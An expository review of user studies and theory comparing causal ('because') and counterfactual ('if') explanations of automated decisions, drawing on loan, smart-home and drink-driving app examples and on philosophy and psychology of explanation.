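# Causal and counterfactual explanations of automated decisions: what user studies show about which people prefer

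## Two ways to explain what an automated system did

An automated decision system takes in data about a person or situation and returns an outcome, such as rejecting a loan application, switching on a lamp in a smart home or changing lanes in a self-driving car. People affected by these outcomes often want to know why they happened, and explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for telling them. Two forms of explanation are common for single decisions. A causal explanation states that the outcome happened because of some actual feature, condition or rule ("A because B"). A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for another outcome to occur ("if not B, then not A"). Researchers have tested both forms with people to learn which they prefer, which they understand better and which helps them act, and the form people prefer may not be the one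 that does best on the other two measures.

### One refused loan, two sentences

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made counterfactual explanations popular in machine learning with the example of a bank customer who earns £30,000 a year and fails to get a loan. The bank could write to her in either form:

- Causal: "We refused your loan because your income was £30,000."
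- Counterfactual: "If your income had been £45,000, we would have approved your loan."

She learns from the causal sentence which fact counted against her, and she can object if the bank has her income wrong. She does not learn how much more she needed. Real "because" sentences can be even less informative. US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a notice may list only "length of residence", without adding that the residence was too short.

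The counterfactual sentence tells her what would have to change and by how much, but not how to bring that change about, an objection Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) raise in *Algorithmic Recourse*. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a borrower who changes employer for a higher salary also resets her length of employment, and she may be refused again if the model counts that too. The counterfactual also leaves out other factors that counted against her. A customer with a bankruptcy on file might read only about the extra income that would have outweighed it. Barocas and colleagues see a case for also disclosing the factors that weighed heavily against her, even when she can do little about them soon.

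Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, hold that a counterfactual does not explicitly answer "why" and instead suggests how to get the desired result. Wachter and colleagues list three aims of explanation (understanding the decision, contesting it, and changing the next one) and think counterfactuals serve all of them. The disagreement is partly about words, since a customer who learns that an income of £45,000 would have sufficed also learns that income mattered. But Wachter and colleagues' own example includes both kinds of explanation, first a "because" statement and then an "if" statement. User studies test the two separately, so a result in favour of the counterfactual statement alone concerns only half of what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

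### What "because" covers

In most experiments that compare the two forms, a causal explanation is one sentence about one case. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed people the output of a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. A typical causal explanation was "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and the matching counterfactual was that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3.

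Such a sentence is much weaker than an IF-THEN rule that covers all cases. MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing infections, used rules like this one: if the organism is a gram-negative coccus, there is fairly strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. A reader can apply that rule to the next patient. But a reader who learns that John drank 4 units can't conclude much about Mary, because the app also uses weight, gender, drinking time and whether the stomach is full. Because of this difference, which Warren and colleagues also note, findings about rules may not apply to one-case sentences.

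A formal causal model is stronger still. It consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others, so one can calculate what happens when someone changes a variable directly. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) illustrates the difference with an imaginary bank that grants a loan when annual income plus five times savings reaches $225,000. Customers with more than a million in savings also rent a safety deposit box there. The rule "IF the customer has a box, THEN she gets the loan" holds without exception, but renting a box doesn't help anyone get a loan, and a causal model rules out advising customers to rent one. Warren and colleagues did not use such a model for the causal explanations in their study. They put "because" before an input whose change would have flipped the app's decision.

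At the same bank, a causal explanation can be true when the corresponding counterfactual is false. Suppose a customer has an income of $250,000 and savings of $125,000. Her income is enough for approval by itself, so "we approved your loan because your income was $250,000" is a fair explanation. But her savings are also enough, since five times 125,000 is 625,000, so "if your income had been lower, we would have refused" is false. A counterfactual has to cite something the outcome depended on, while a causal explanation may cite something merely sufficient for it.

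### The counterfactual as a search for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement with two parts. A system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values; had those variables taken other values, with everything else constant, it would have returned a different score. Ideally the change is minimal, meaning the smallest alteration that produces the other outcome. They turn this into an optimisation problem:

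min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is the imagined applicant the search looks for. The function f is the decision model, which stays fixed, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The squared term measures how far the model's output for the imagined applicant is from y′, and the distance d(x, x′) measures how much the imagined applicant differs from the real one. The weight λ sets how heavily a miss is penalized, and in practice it is raised step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

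Beckers adapted the bank example above from Karimi and colleagues, whose applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Her score f(x) is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, and the target y′ is 225,000. Either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would alone be enough to reach the target.

Which of them is nearer depends on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical person in the data lies from the middle value, and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for balances. The rise in salary then has a distance of 25,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.25, and the rise in balance has a distance of 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5. The bank would therefore write, "If your balance had been $30,000, we would have approved your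 loan." Making half of each rise would give a distance of 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875, which is more than changing the balance alone. This is why the recommended distance tends to produce short explanations with few changes.

Now suppose that balances vary less, with a typical deviation of only $2,000. The change in balance then counts as a distance of 2.5, and the letter names salary instead. An unscaled squared distance gives another letter, with about $960 more in salary and about $4,810 more in the bank. Changing the definition of "close" changes the letter even though the applicant and the model stay the same. The mathematics doesn't determine which definition matches what people find close.

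The search can also return changes that nobody could carry out. Wachter and colleagues ran it on a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For the two black students in their illustration, the smallest set of changes that would produce an average predicted grade included being white. This is useless as advice but valuable as grounds for contesting a decision, because it shows that the prediction depends on race. A counterfactual therefore needs to be actionable, meaning that the user can carry out the changes, only when it is meant as advice.

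The clause "with everything else constant" can also overstate the change an applicant needs to make. Karimi and colleagues calculate that if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. The $100,000 salary given in the letter was therefore $15,000 too high. Wachter and colleagues left out such causal links on purpose, because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay reader. Beckers accepts the lower figure but warns that an applicant who hears "$85,000" may feel free to spend her savings, so the explanation should also state what she must not change.

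### Fact and foil

Both sentences answer a question, which *Generation of Counterfactual Explanations in Smart Environments* (Trapp, 2024) describes using two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the outcome that occurred, and the foil is the alternative the user expected or wanted. For the bank customer, the fact is the refusal and the foil is the approval. Her question is contrastive because it asks why she was refused rather than approved, even if she says only "why did you refuse me?" According to a philosophical tradition that holds all explanation to be contrastive, people generally leave the contrast unspoken in this way.

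Either kind of explanation can answer the customer. "Because your income was £30,000" answers "why refused rather than approved?" without mentioning approval. A counterfactual has to name the foil (here, approval) because it describes how to reach it, so it is more likely to fail if the system guesses the wrong foil. If the customer wanted to know why she did not get a smaller loan, telling her that an income of £45,000 would have secured the full amount does not answer her question. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), which applies the minimal-change idea to rule-based smart homes, states that its method assumes a correct foil. A causal explanation names no foil, so it can still hold if the guess is wrong, though it may cite a feature that has little to do with what the user wanted to know.

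### What a study means by "prefer"

Preference is usually a subjective measure, based on what people report. Researchers collect these reports mainly through rankings and ratings. In a ranking, participants put explanations in order, which forces a choice but doesn't show how strongly they prefer one to another. In a rating, participants score each explanation on a scale, which shows the size of the gap and allows ties.

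*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes *CounterEval*, a dataset that contains 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual scenarios on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, such as feasibility and trust. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated counterfactuals on five dimensions using a four-point scale. Both studies help distinguish good counterfactuals from bad ones, but they can't show whether people would have preferred causal explanations, because neither showed participants any.

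Many researchers use a ready-made questionnaire. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, published an Explanation Satisfaction Scale of eight statements, each answered on a five-point scale from disagreement to strong agreement. Participants judge, for instance, whether the explanation is detailed enough, is useful to their goals, and helps them judge when to trust the system. Studies still use the scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) pairs it with a separate trust questionnaire, as Warren and colleagues had done. Agreement with the first satisfaction item, which is about understanding how the system works, shows only that people feel they understand it. The trust items in Warren and colleagues' version concern the app, including whether it works quickly, rather than the explanation.

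An objective measure records what people can do after the explanation. Warren and colleagues had participants judge 40 drinkers with feedback and explanations, then another 40 without either, and counted how often their answers matched the app's. This tests understanding. Testing whether an explanation also helps people act requires a task in which they follow the advice and doing so has consequences.

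A study's design also affects what "prefer" can mean. In a within-subject design, such as the one Trapp and colleagues used with 17 people, each participant sees both kinds of explanation. Comparing each person's responses to both makes small samples more informative, but seeing the explanations side by side may draw attention to differences people would never notice in daily use. In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one kind. Warren and colleagues split 127 people into a counterfactual group, a causal group and a control group that read a bare description of the outcome. Because no participant chooses between explanations in such a study, a "preference" is a difference between the average ratings of different groups, and detecting it takes far more participants. Many studies have too few. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews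 121 user studies of explanations, 81 of which had fewer than 100 participants.

### Many methods, few users

The choice between the two forms matters in practice because developers have already put a lot of work into one of them, counterfactuals. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, counted 100 distinct methods for generating them and checked 117 papers for user studies. Thirty-six papers (31%) reported a user study of any kind. Only 25 (21%) tested the specific method they proposed, and just seven compared one method with another. Both Warren and colleagues and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) mistakenly cite 21% as the share of papers with any user testing, when that share was 31%.

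A newer and broader count found a much smaller share of papers with human testing. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database for papers on explainable AI of all kinds and confirmed human testing in 128 of the 18,254 they found, or 0.7%. This is probably a large underestimate, because they checked only papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms left out the common phrase "user study". Still, they point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

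Without such tests, the formula's assumption that the smallest change makes the best explanation is a guess about people. The limited evidence goes partly against it. Keane and colleagues report a series of experiments from the University of Ulm in which participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features well above those with one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* cites a 2024 user study by Tominaga and colleagues in which counterfactuals built for closeness and few changes often failed to match what users preferred. Keane and colleagues also report that many existing user tests compare a counterfactual with no explanation at all, so a better result for the counterfactual doesn't show whether a plain causal explanation would have done just as well.

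## What philosophy and psychology say people want from an explanation

Few developers have run user studies, so those who favour counterfactual explanations often defend them with a claim about people in general, that someone who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else. In explainable AI (XAI), the claim comes mainly from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of the social science of explanation published in a journal in 2019. Miller took it from philosophers and psychologists who had developed it years earlier, mostly for "because" sentences.

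### What makes the difference

Lipton, who supplied the terms "fact" and "foil", defends the view in his 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* that to explain something is to give its cause. But every event has many causes, and people cite only a few of them. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, yet normally only the spark explains it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton adds that the choice depends on who is asking. An Indian farmer may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization points to the government's failure to store food. The farmer is explaining why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why India has one when other countries do not.

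Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good explanation of why the fact occurred rather than the foil must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis on the brain, and Jones does not. "Because Smith had syphilis" explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones did not have syphilis. If both men had it, the sentence still correctly names a cause of Smith's paresis, but it does not explain why Jones didn't develop it.

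The philosopher David Lewis, whose essay *Causal Explanation* distinguishes plain from contrastive why-questions, proposed a counterfactual test for contrastive explanations. They should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to see friends doesn't explain the choice, since he had friends in both places and the same wish could have taken him to Oxford. Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited him as well. The Monash invitation would then still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases, such as Monash inviting Lewis when Oxford did not.

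He still gives counterfactuals a role. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill often wants to know about Smith alone, and what would have been different earlier had Smith stayed healthy. This is a backward counterfactual, which reasons from a changed outcome to a changed past. A forward counterfactual, such as "If nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit", reasons from cause to effect. Backward counterfactuals tend to be very vague. If India had escaped the famine, there might have been no drought, or the government might have had enough food in store. A specific foil removes much of the vagueness. Asking why the famine happened this year rather than in other years holds fixed whatever the years have in common, including the lack of reserves, and leaves the drought as the answer.

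Wachter and colleagues also work backward when they search for the nearest approval, but they use a distance formula to decide what stays fixed. For Lipton, the person asking decides this by choosing a foil, the case she compares with her own. Suppose a customer who was refused a loan compares herself with a colleague who got one and has the same salary but more savings. Their salaries match, so the explanation is the difference in savings, even if the formula rates a pay rise as the smaller change.

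Lipton also argues that a complete explanation may not help people act. Suppose the owner of a car that is belching black smoke receives a full scientific explanation, with the laws of nature and all the conditions from which the smoke follows. Many of those conditions also keep the car running, so removing one might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A mechanic could answer that in a plain causal sentence, such as "because the air filter is blocked".

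### Explanation as conversation

In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, the psychologist Hilton (1991) argues that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", and that the question and its answer should be studied together. He uses the example of why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. If the question means "when they could have won by conventional means", the usual justification is that an invasion would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The fact that the two countries were at war doesn't answer this question, because they would have been at war either way. If the question means "on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer might be that the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation in 1945.

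An explanation is also a contribution to a conversation, so Hilton applies the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, which are to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Miller reports an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which people followed these rules. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly already knew about George's character, others about the circumstances of the fight, and others about neither. Participants adapted their explanations to what the partner knew, citing abnormal factors they believed the partner did not know.

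More information isn't always better. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller also describes, people predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both groups, apparently because people assumed that everything they were told mattered. The effect disappeared in a later study in which researchers told participants that the details were chosen at random.

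These rules can favour either explanation for the refused bank customer. She knows her own income, so "because your income was £30,000" may seem to give her nothing new, while the counterfactual includes a figure she didn't know, £45,000. But if she only wants to know whether the bank refused her because of her income or an old debt, the causal sentence is enough, and the extra figure is more than she asked for.

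Hilton also distinguishes explaining an event, which means looking for what was different this time, from judging what someone is like, which means looking for what stays the same across many events. Suppose Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone helps Linda, and Paul helps almost everyone, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. In experiments with this pattern of information, people mostly attribute the event to something about the occasion, yet they would probably also conclude that Paul is a helpful person. The distinction matters for measuring understanding because a user who has to predict a system's next decision needs to know what the system is like, and even an excellent answer to "why this decision rather than that one?" may not help her much with that.

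### Knowing what would change the outcome

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) comes closest to giving counterfactuals a central place. Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, so that one can answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". These questions are about interventions, which are changes to one factor that affect the outcome only through that factor. People need not be able to carry out an intervention, as long as the explanation correctly describes what would happen if they did.

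Woodward's theory is about causal explanation, so it doesn't settle the matter in favour of "if" sentences. On his view, a causal claim concerns what would happen under an intervention, so a true "because" sentence carries some of the same information as an "if" sentence. A counterfactual explanation also answers only one what-if question, while a customer who knows the approval rule of Beckers's imaginary bank can answer as many as they like. Someone who wanted what Woodward describes would presumably choose the rule over either sentence.

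*Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) combines Woodward's idea with the conversational one to work out what a listener can learn from "because". In its example, Bob asks why a house caught fire. He already knows that the roof was thatched and that it hadn't rained, but he doesn't know which of these causes fires. The answer "Because it had a thatched roof" repeats a fact he knew, but he learns from it that thatch can cause fires.

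They measure how good the answer is by what Bob can do with it:

goodness(m) = sum over actions a of π(a | m) · R(a)

Here m is the answer Bob hears, π(a | m) is the probability that he then chooses action a, and R(a) is the reward for that action in the actual world. When the speaker doesn't know what Bob plans to do, Harding and colleagues substitute a "manipulation game". Bob picks one factor to change and scores a point in each imagined situation where changing it would start or prevent the fire.

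Suppose exactly one of the two factors matters and Bob thinks each equally likely. Before he hears an answer, he picks at random, so his expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The answer rules out the other factor, so he now picks the roof every time and scores 1. He has learned from the answer what would have prevented the fire, even though it contained no "if".

Once Bob knows that the thatch mattered, he can work out the alternative, because a roof is either thatched or not. The bank customer can't do that with income, since the causal sentence doesn't tell her the threshold. If people value explanations for the what-if questions they answer, the counterfactual should have a clear advantage for quantities with an unknown threshold and little or none for yes-or-no features.

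### From contrastive questions to counterfactual answers

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four main conclusions for AI. People ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two selected causes instead of a complete list. They find probabilities less satisfying than causes. Explanation is also social, so it depends on what the explainer thinks the other person believes. Miller calls the first conclusion perhaps the most important, and suggests that lay people will find contrastive explanations more intuitive and valuable because their minds seem built to process them.

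Other writers moved quickly from "contrastive" to "counterfactual". According to *Semantics and explanation* (2020), the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues embody Miller's principles of everyday explanation, most strikingly because they are contrastive. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) simply defines a contrastive explanation as one that can deal with questions such as how to alter the data to get another outcome, and calls it "human-friendly". Written out in full, the argument that such passages invite is this:

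1. When people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened rather than something else.
2. A counterfactual explanation states a contrast of this kind.
3. People prefer explanations that fit the question they are asking.
4. So people will prefer counterfactual explanations to causal ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether every request for an explanation is contrastive. Miller writes that people request only contrastive explanations, but he notes that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions don't imply a contrast with an alternative. On their view, people ask these questions out of curiosity, to learn how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. Others, including David-Hillel Ruben and Michael Strevens, have tried to analyse contrastive explanations as built at least partly from ordinary ones. The disagreement may matter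 little when a customer is refused a loan, because the customer plainly expected or hoped for something else, but it matters more when a smart home user is merely curious about why the lamp is on.

The second premise contains an ambiguity that Miller warned about. Some authors call the foil a "counterfactual" because it is an outcome that did not occur, but in theories of causation a counterfactual is a situation in which the cause did not occur. The customer's foil is the approval, and the counterfactual in Miller's sense is the higher income she did not have. A counterfactual explanation mentions both, so the premise is true. But the customer asks only about outcomes. An answer to "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" does not have to describe an imaginary income.

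The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true, because a causal explanation can fit the question just as well. The Difference Condition requires an actual cause that is present in one case and missing from the other, and people normally use "because" to cite such a cause. Miller's own example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why the program labelled a picture a beetle instead of a spider, one can cite the animal's six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and stinger, which gives an explanation that is both contrastive and causal.

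The matching counterfactual is harder to get right because it has to cite enough of the differences to change the outcome to the foil, while a causal answer needs to cite only a relevant difference. "If it had had eight legs, I would have labelled it a spider" is true only if eight legs would have been enough. A program that also checks for wings might not have given that label to an eight-legged animal with wings.

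So the contrastive account gives developers good reason to mention the feature that separates the outcome from the alternative the user had in mind, but much less reason to put that feature after "if" instead of "because". If people cared only about fitting the contrast, they should like two sentences that cite the same feature, like those in Warren and colleagues' drink-driving study, about equally. Defenders of the argument could reply that a counterfactual spells out the contrast, while a "because" sentence leaves the listener to work it out. Whether that makes a difference depends on how people process the two sentences.

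### One situation in mind, or two

Ruth Byrne, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, proposes a dual-possibility theory of what people picture when they understand a sentence. According to the theory, people who hear the causal sentence "because I had extra time, I got high marks" at first picture only the situation it describes, though they can think of alternatives afterwards. The counterfactual "if I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" makes them picture two situations from the start. One is the conjecture, with extra time and high marks, and the other is what the speaker takes to be fact, with neither.

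The most direct evidence comes from eye tracking. Orenes and colleagues (2022) tracked where participants looked on a screen as they listened to counterfactual and causal sentences, for example about whether someone who arrived early bought roses. After a counterfactual, people looked at both the item that matched the conjecture and the one that matched the facts, whereas after a causal sentence they looked only at the item that matched the facts. This is good evidence that the two forms bring different things to mind, even when they concern the same events. But eye movements don't show whether people found either kind of sentence helpful.

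Other experiments suggest that a counterfactual conveys more because it brings a second situation to mind. People draw more inferences from counterfactuals than from factual statements. McCloy and Byrne (2002) also found that after people read or came up with a counterfactual, such as "with extra time, the marks would have been high", they more readily judged that the lack of time had caused the poor result. A counterfactual explanation may therefore give readers most of what a causal one would, plus the alternative.

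Counterfactuals take more effort than causal explanations, since people have to keep two situations in mind instead of one. McEleney and Byrne (2006) asked participants to imagine living through a series of fictional events, including a move to a new town, and to write diary entries about them. The entries contained about twice as many causal thoughts ("I haven't made any friends yet because I didn't go to my neighbour's party") as counterfactual ones ("I would have made friends by now if I had gone"). Dual-possibility theory attributes the difference to the extra effort. But the study measured what people produce unprompted, and reading a counterfactual that a machine has generated should be easier than thinking one up. People might well like receiving counterfactual explanations even though they produce them less often than causal ones.

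When people imagine counterfactuals, they tend to pick different features than when they name causes. Mandel and Lehman (1996) compared the causes people gave for a car crash with the ways they imagined it turning out differently. People named the drunk driver as the cause, but when they imagined how the victim could have escaped, they focused on background conditions, such as the route he took home. Driving home by the usual road doesn't cause crashes in general, but taking another road would have prevented this one.

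This result complicates any comparison of the two forms. A bank clerk speaking in her own words might explain a refusal with "because you went bankrupt last year", but say "if you had asked for a smaller loan" when suggesting how things could have gone differently. A customer who preferred one answer might be reacting to the bankruptcy or the loan amount rather than the wording. To isolate the wording, experimenters have to make both sentences cite the same feature, but people might not have produced those sentences themselves.

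Byrne (2019) says in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that some counterfactuals help people more than others, and that AI researchers can use the ones people create as a guide. A program that looks only for the smallest change in the data may often choose a feature that no person would have chosen.

### When "if only" is useful

The psychologist Neal Roese and his collaborators see counterfactual thoughts mainly as preparation for the future. People tend to have these thoughts after something bad happens, and the useful ones describe how things could have gone better. For example, a student who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" has the beginnings of a plan to study more next time.

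If Roese is right, counterfactual explanations suit some situations much better than others. A refused applicant who can apply again and can change the feature in question is in the same position as the student. An approved applicant has nothing to repair. She could learn that a lower income would have led to a refusal, but this shows her how things could have gone worse, and the only plan it suggests is to keep her income from falling. A counterfactual gives no plan to someone refused because of her age, since she can't change it.

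People also use counterfactuals to assign blame and to excuse themselves, as in "I would have done better if they had given me more time." When a bank tells a customer "if you had earned more", the words may sound like a reproach, and she might think less of the explanation even though it tells her exactly what to do.

### How many causes people want

Other research has examined how complicated an explanation people like. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo (2007), participants learned that disease A causes two symptoms, while diseases B and C cause one symptom each. They then read about a patient with both symptoms. Most found "she has disease A" more satisfying than "she has disease B and disease C". This preference persisted until participants had considerable evidence that the two-disease explanation was more probable.

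Dai (2025) tested the strength of the preference in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, a doctoral thesis with 13 experiments and 2,756 participants. In the first six experiments, people liked an explanation better if it included something they could control, such as a disease that responds to medication instead of one with no known treatment. But simplicity mattered more, and participants chose a simple explanation even when only the complex one included something they could control. Counterfactual explanations weakened this strong preference for simplicity. This fits Byrne's theory, since people who already have an alternative in mind may be more willing to consider a complicated one.

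The preference for simplicity depends on the task. Lombrozo's participants were making a diagnosis, reasoning from effects back to causes. Johnson and colleagues (2019) found that people making a prediction, reasoning from causes to effects, tended to favour complexity. They tended to judge that a person with diseases B and C was more likely to have both symptoms than a person with disease A alone. In a 2024 talk, *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, Byrne said that designers of automated explanations should attend to this difference between prediction and diagnosis.

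In two experiments with a mock decision app, Dai found that participants' accuracy depended on whether they had to predict effects from causes or diagnose causes from effects. Explanations about the past ("if you had") and about the future ("if you do") worked equally well for both understanding and satisfaction. An objective measure of understanding therefore partly reflects which kind of question the experimenter asks.

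People sometimes prefer explanations with more causes. Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked about everyday puzzles, such as why China's population was growing despite the one-child policy. Participants preferred explanations that listed several causes, apparently because they wanted a full account of the puzzle. The Ulm ratings of counterfactuals with several changed features suggest a similar preference.

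The disease experiments are not evidence that people will like causal explanations more than counterfactual ones. A one-feature counterfactual and a one-feature causal explanation cite the same number of causes, so they are equally simple in Lombrozo's sense. The causal explanation is simpler only in Byrne's sense, which counts the situations a reader has to picture.

### Rival predictions about preference

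These theories lead to different expectations for a study that shows people both forms. On Lipton's account, a good explanation cites the difference between fact and foil, so people should show little preference when both sentences cite the same feature. Any preference for the counterfactual should grow when the foil is hard to guess, because the counterfactual states it, and should reverse when the system states the wrong foil.

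On Woodward's account, the better explanation is the one that lets the user answer more what-if questions. Counterfactuals should therefore do well for features such as income or units of alcohol, where they give a figure that the causal sentence lacks, but should have no such advantage for features that are simply present or absent. If Roese is right, people should prefer counterfactuals after a refusal they can do something about, and care less about them after an approval or when nothing can be changed. Hilton would expect preferences to vary with what each person already knows, and some users to want neither form. For example, a passenger who asks why the car changed lane may want a purpose-based explanation, which gives the car's goal.

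Byrne's theory is the hardest to test by asking people which form they prefer. People should prefer counterfactuals if they value the richer picture but causal explanations if they mind the effort, so either result would fit. The theory therefore needs an independent way to determine when the effort outweighs the benefit. A study could vary the effort directly, for instance by giving people less time or a second task to do simultaneously, and check whether their preference shifts towards causal explanations.

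None of the theories implies that the form people like better will also teach them more, and there is good reason to doubt that it will. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and helicopters. The ratings started high, dropped after people tried to write a step-by-step explanation, and dropped further after a diagnostic question, such as how to pick the lock. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A counterfactual that brings two vivid situations to mind could make people feel they understand more without improving their predictions, and tests on AI decisions have since found cases where the explanations people liked best were not the ones that most improved their accuracy.

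Byrne's theory makes a firmer prediction about how subject matter affects preferences. People can easily picture two versions of a situation when they know the subject. Most adults can imagine having the same drinks on a full stomach and on an empty one, but few can imagine a chemical with a different exposure limit. If people like counterfactuals because they can picture the second version, they should like them less, relative to causal explanations, when the decision is about chemicals than when it is about drinking.

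## Experiments that change only the wording of the explanation

Researchers in Dublin have compared counterfactual ("if") and causal ("because") explanations in pairs that cite the same feature, so a preference for one explanation can't simply be a preference for the feature it mentions. They used two imaginary apps: SafeLimit, the drink-driving app in the study by Warren and colleagues, and ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. People often rated counterfactual explanations above causal ones, but this preference disappeared when the app made mistakes. Counterfactual explanations also did not help people predict the app's decisions significantly better than causal ones did.

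### How SafeLimit works

SafeLimit bases its decisions on five features: weight, gender, units of alcohol, minutes spent drinking, and whether the stomach is full or empty. It estimates blood alcohol with the Widmark equation, an approximate formula, and uses a legal limit of 0.08%.

One practice case was Sarah, a woman of 64 kg who drank 4 units in 90 minutes on a full stomach. The app put her over the limit. Depending on their group, participants read one of three things about her:

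- Counterfactual: Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
- Causal: Sarah is over the limit because she drank 4 units.
- Control: Sarah is over the limit.

A common textbook version of the formula shows why the counterfactual is true:

blood alcohol (%) = 100 × A / (r × W) − 0.015 × t

Here A is the alcohol in grams, W is body weight in grams, t is the time in hours, and r is about 0.55 for women and 0.68 for men. At 10 grams per unit, Sarah's level is 100 × 40 / (0.55 × 64,000) − 0.0225, or about 0.091%. With 3 units it falls to 0.063%. The app's constants may differ, and this version ignores stomach contents. A man with Sarah's other details would be at 0.069%, so "if Sarah had been a man, she would have been under the limit" is also true. Several counterfactuals can fit one decision, and the researchers chose which one participants read.

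They started from a random case and changed one feature until the decision flipped. Alcohol changed in steps of 1 unit, drinking time in steps of 15 minutes and weight in steps of 15 kg, while gender and stomach fullness switched to the other value. If the decision never flipped, they tried another case. They selected 16 cases for each feature, 80 in all, half of them over the limit. This procedure guarantees that both sentences cite something the decision depended on, so it rules out cases like the bank customer whose income and savings were each enough for approval.

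In the training phase, participants answered 40 cases, with "don't know" as an option, and after each answer they saw the app's decision and their group's sentence. In the test phase, they answered 40 new cases without seeing the decision or the sentence. They completed the satisfaction and trust questionnaires at the end. The counterfactual group had 41 people, and the other two groups had 43 each.

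### A clear preference and a small difference in accuracy

| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | .636 | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | .614 | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | .590 | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The accuracy figures cover both phases. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group (p = .003), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The counterfactual group did not do significantly better than the causal group (p = .245), nor did the causal group do significantly better than the control group (p = .186).

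All the gaps are small in practical terms. Out of 80 cases, the counterfactual group got about 51 right on average, the causal group 49 and the control group 47. Someone who guessed "over" or "under" every time would get about 40.

The preprint seems to misreport the size of the one significant difference. It gives a Cohen's d of 0.22, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. But the averages in the same sentence differ by .046 and the standard deviation is .08, which makes d about 0.6. The lower figure doesn't fit the p-value either. In groups of about 42 people, a d of 0.22 gives a test statistic of about 1, less than half the value needed for significance. So the benefit of counterfactuals over a bare description was probably moderate by the usual standards of psychology, though it amounts to only four extra correct answers.

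It is quite possible that counterfactual explanations are slightly better than causal ones for prediction, but this experiment can't establish it. The gap between them corresponds to a d of about 0.26, and an experiment would need more than 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Warren and colleagues also ran a trend test, which supported the order counterfactual, causal, control, from best to worst.

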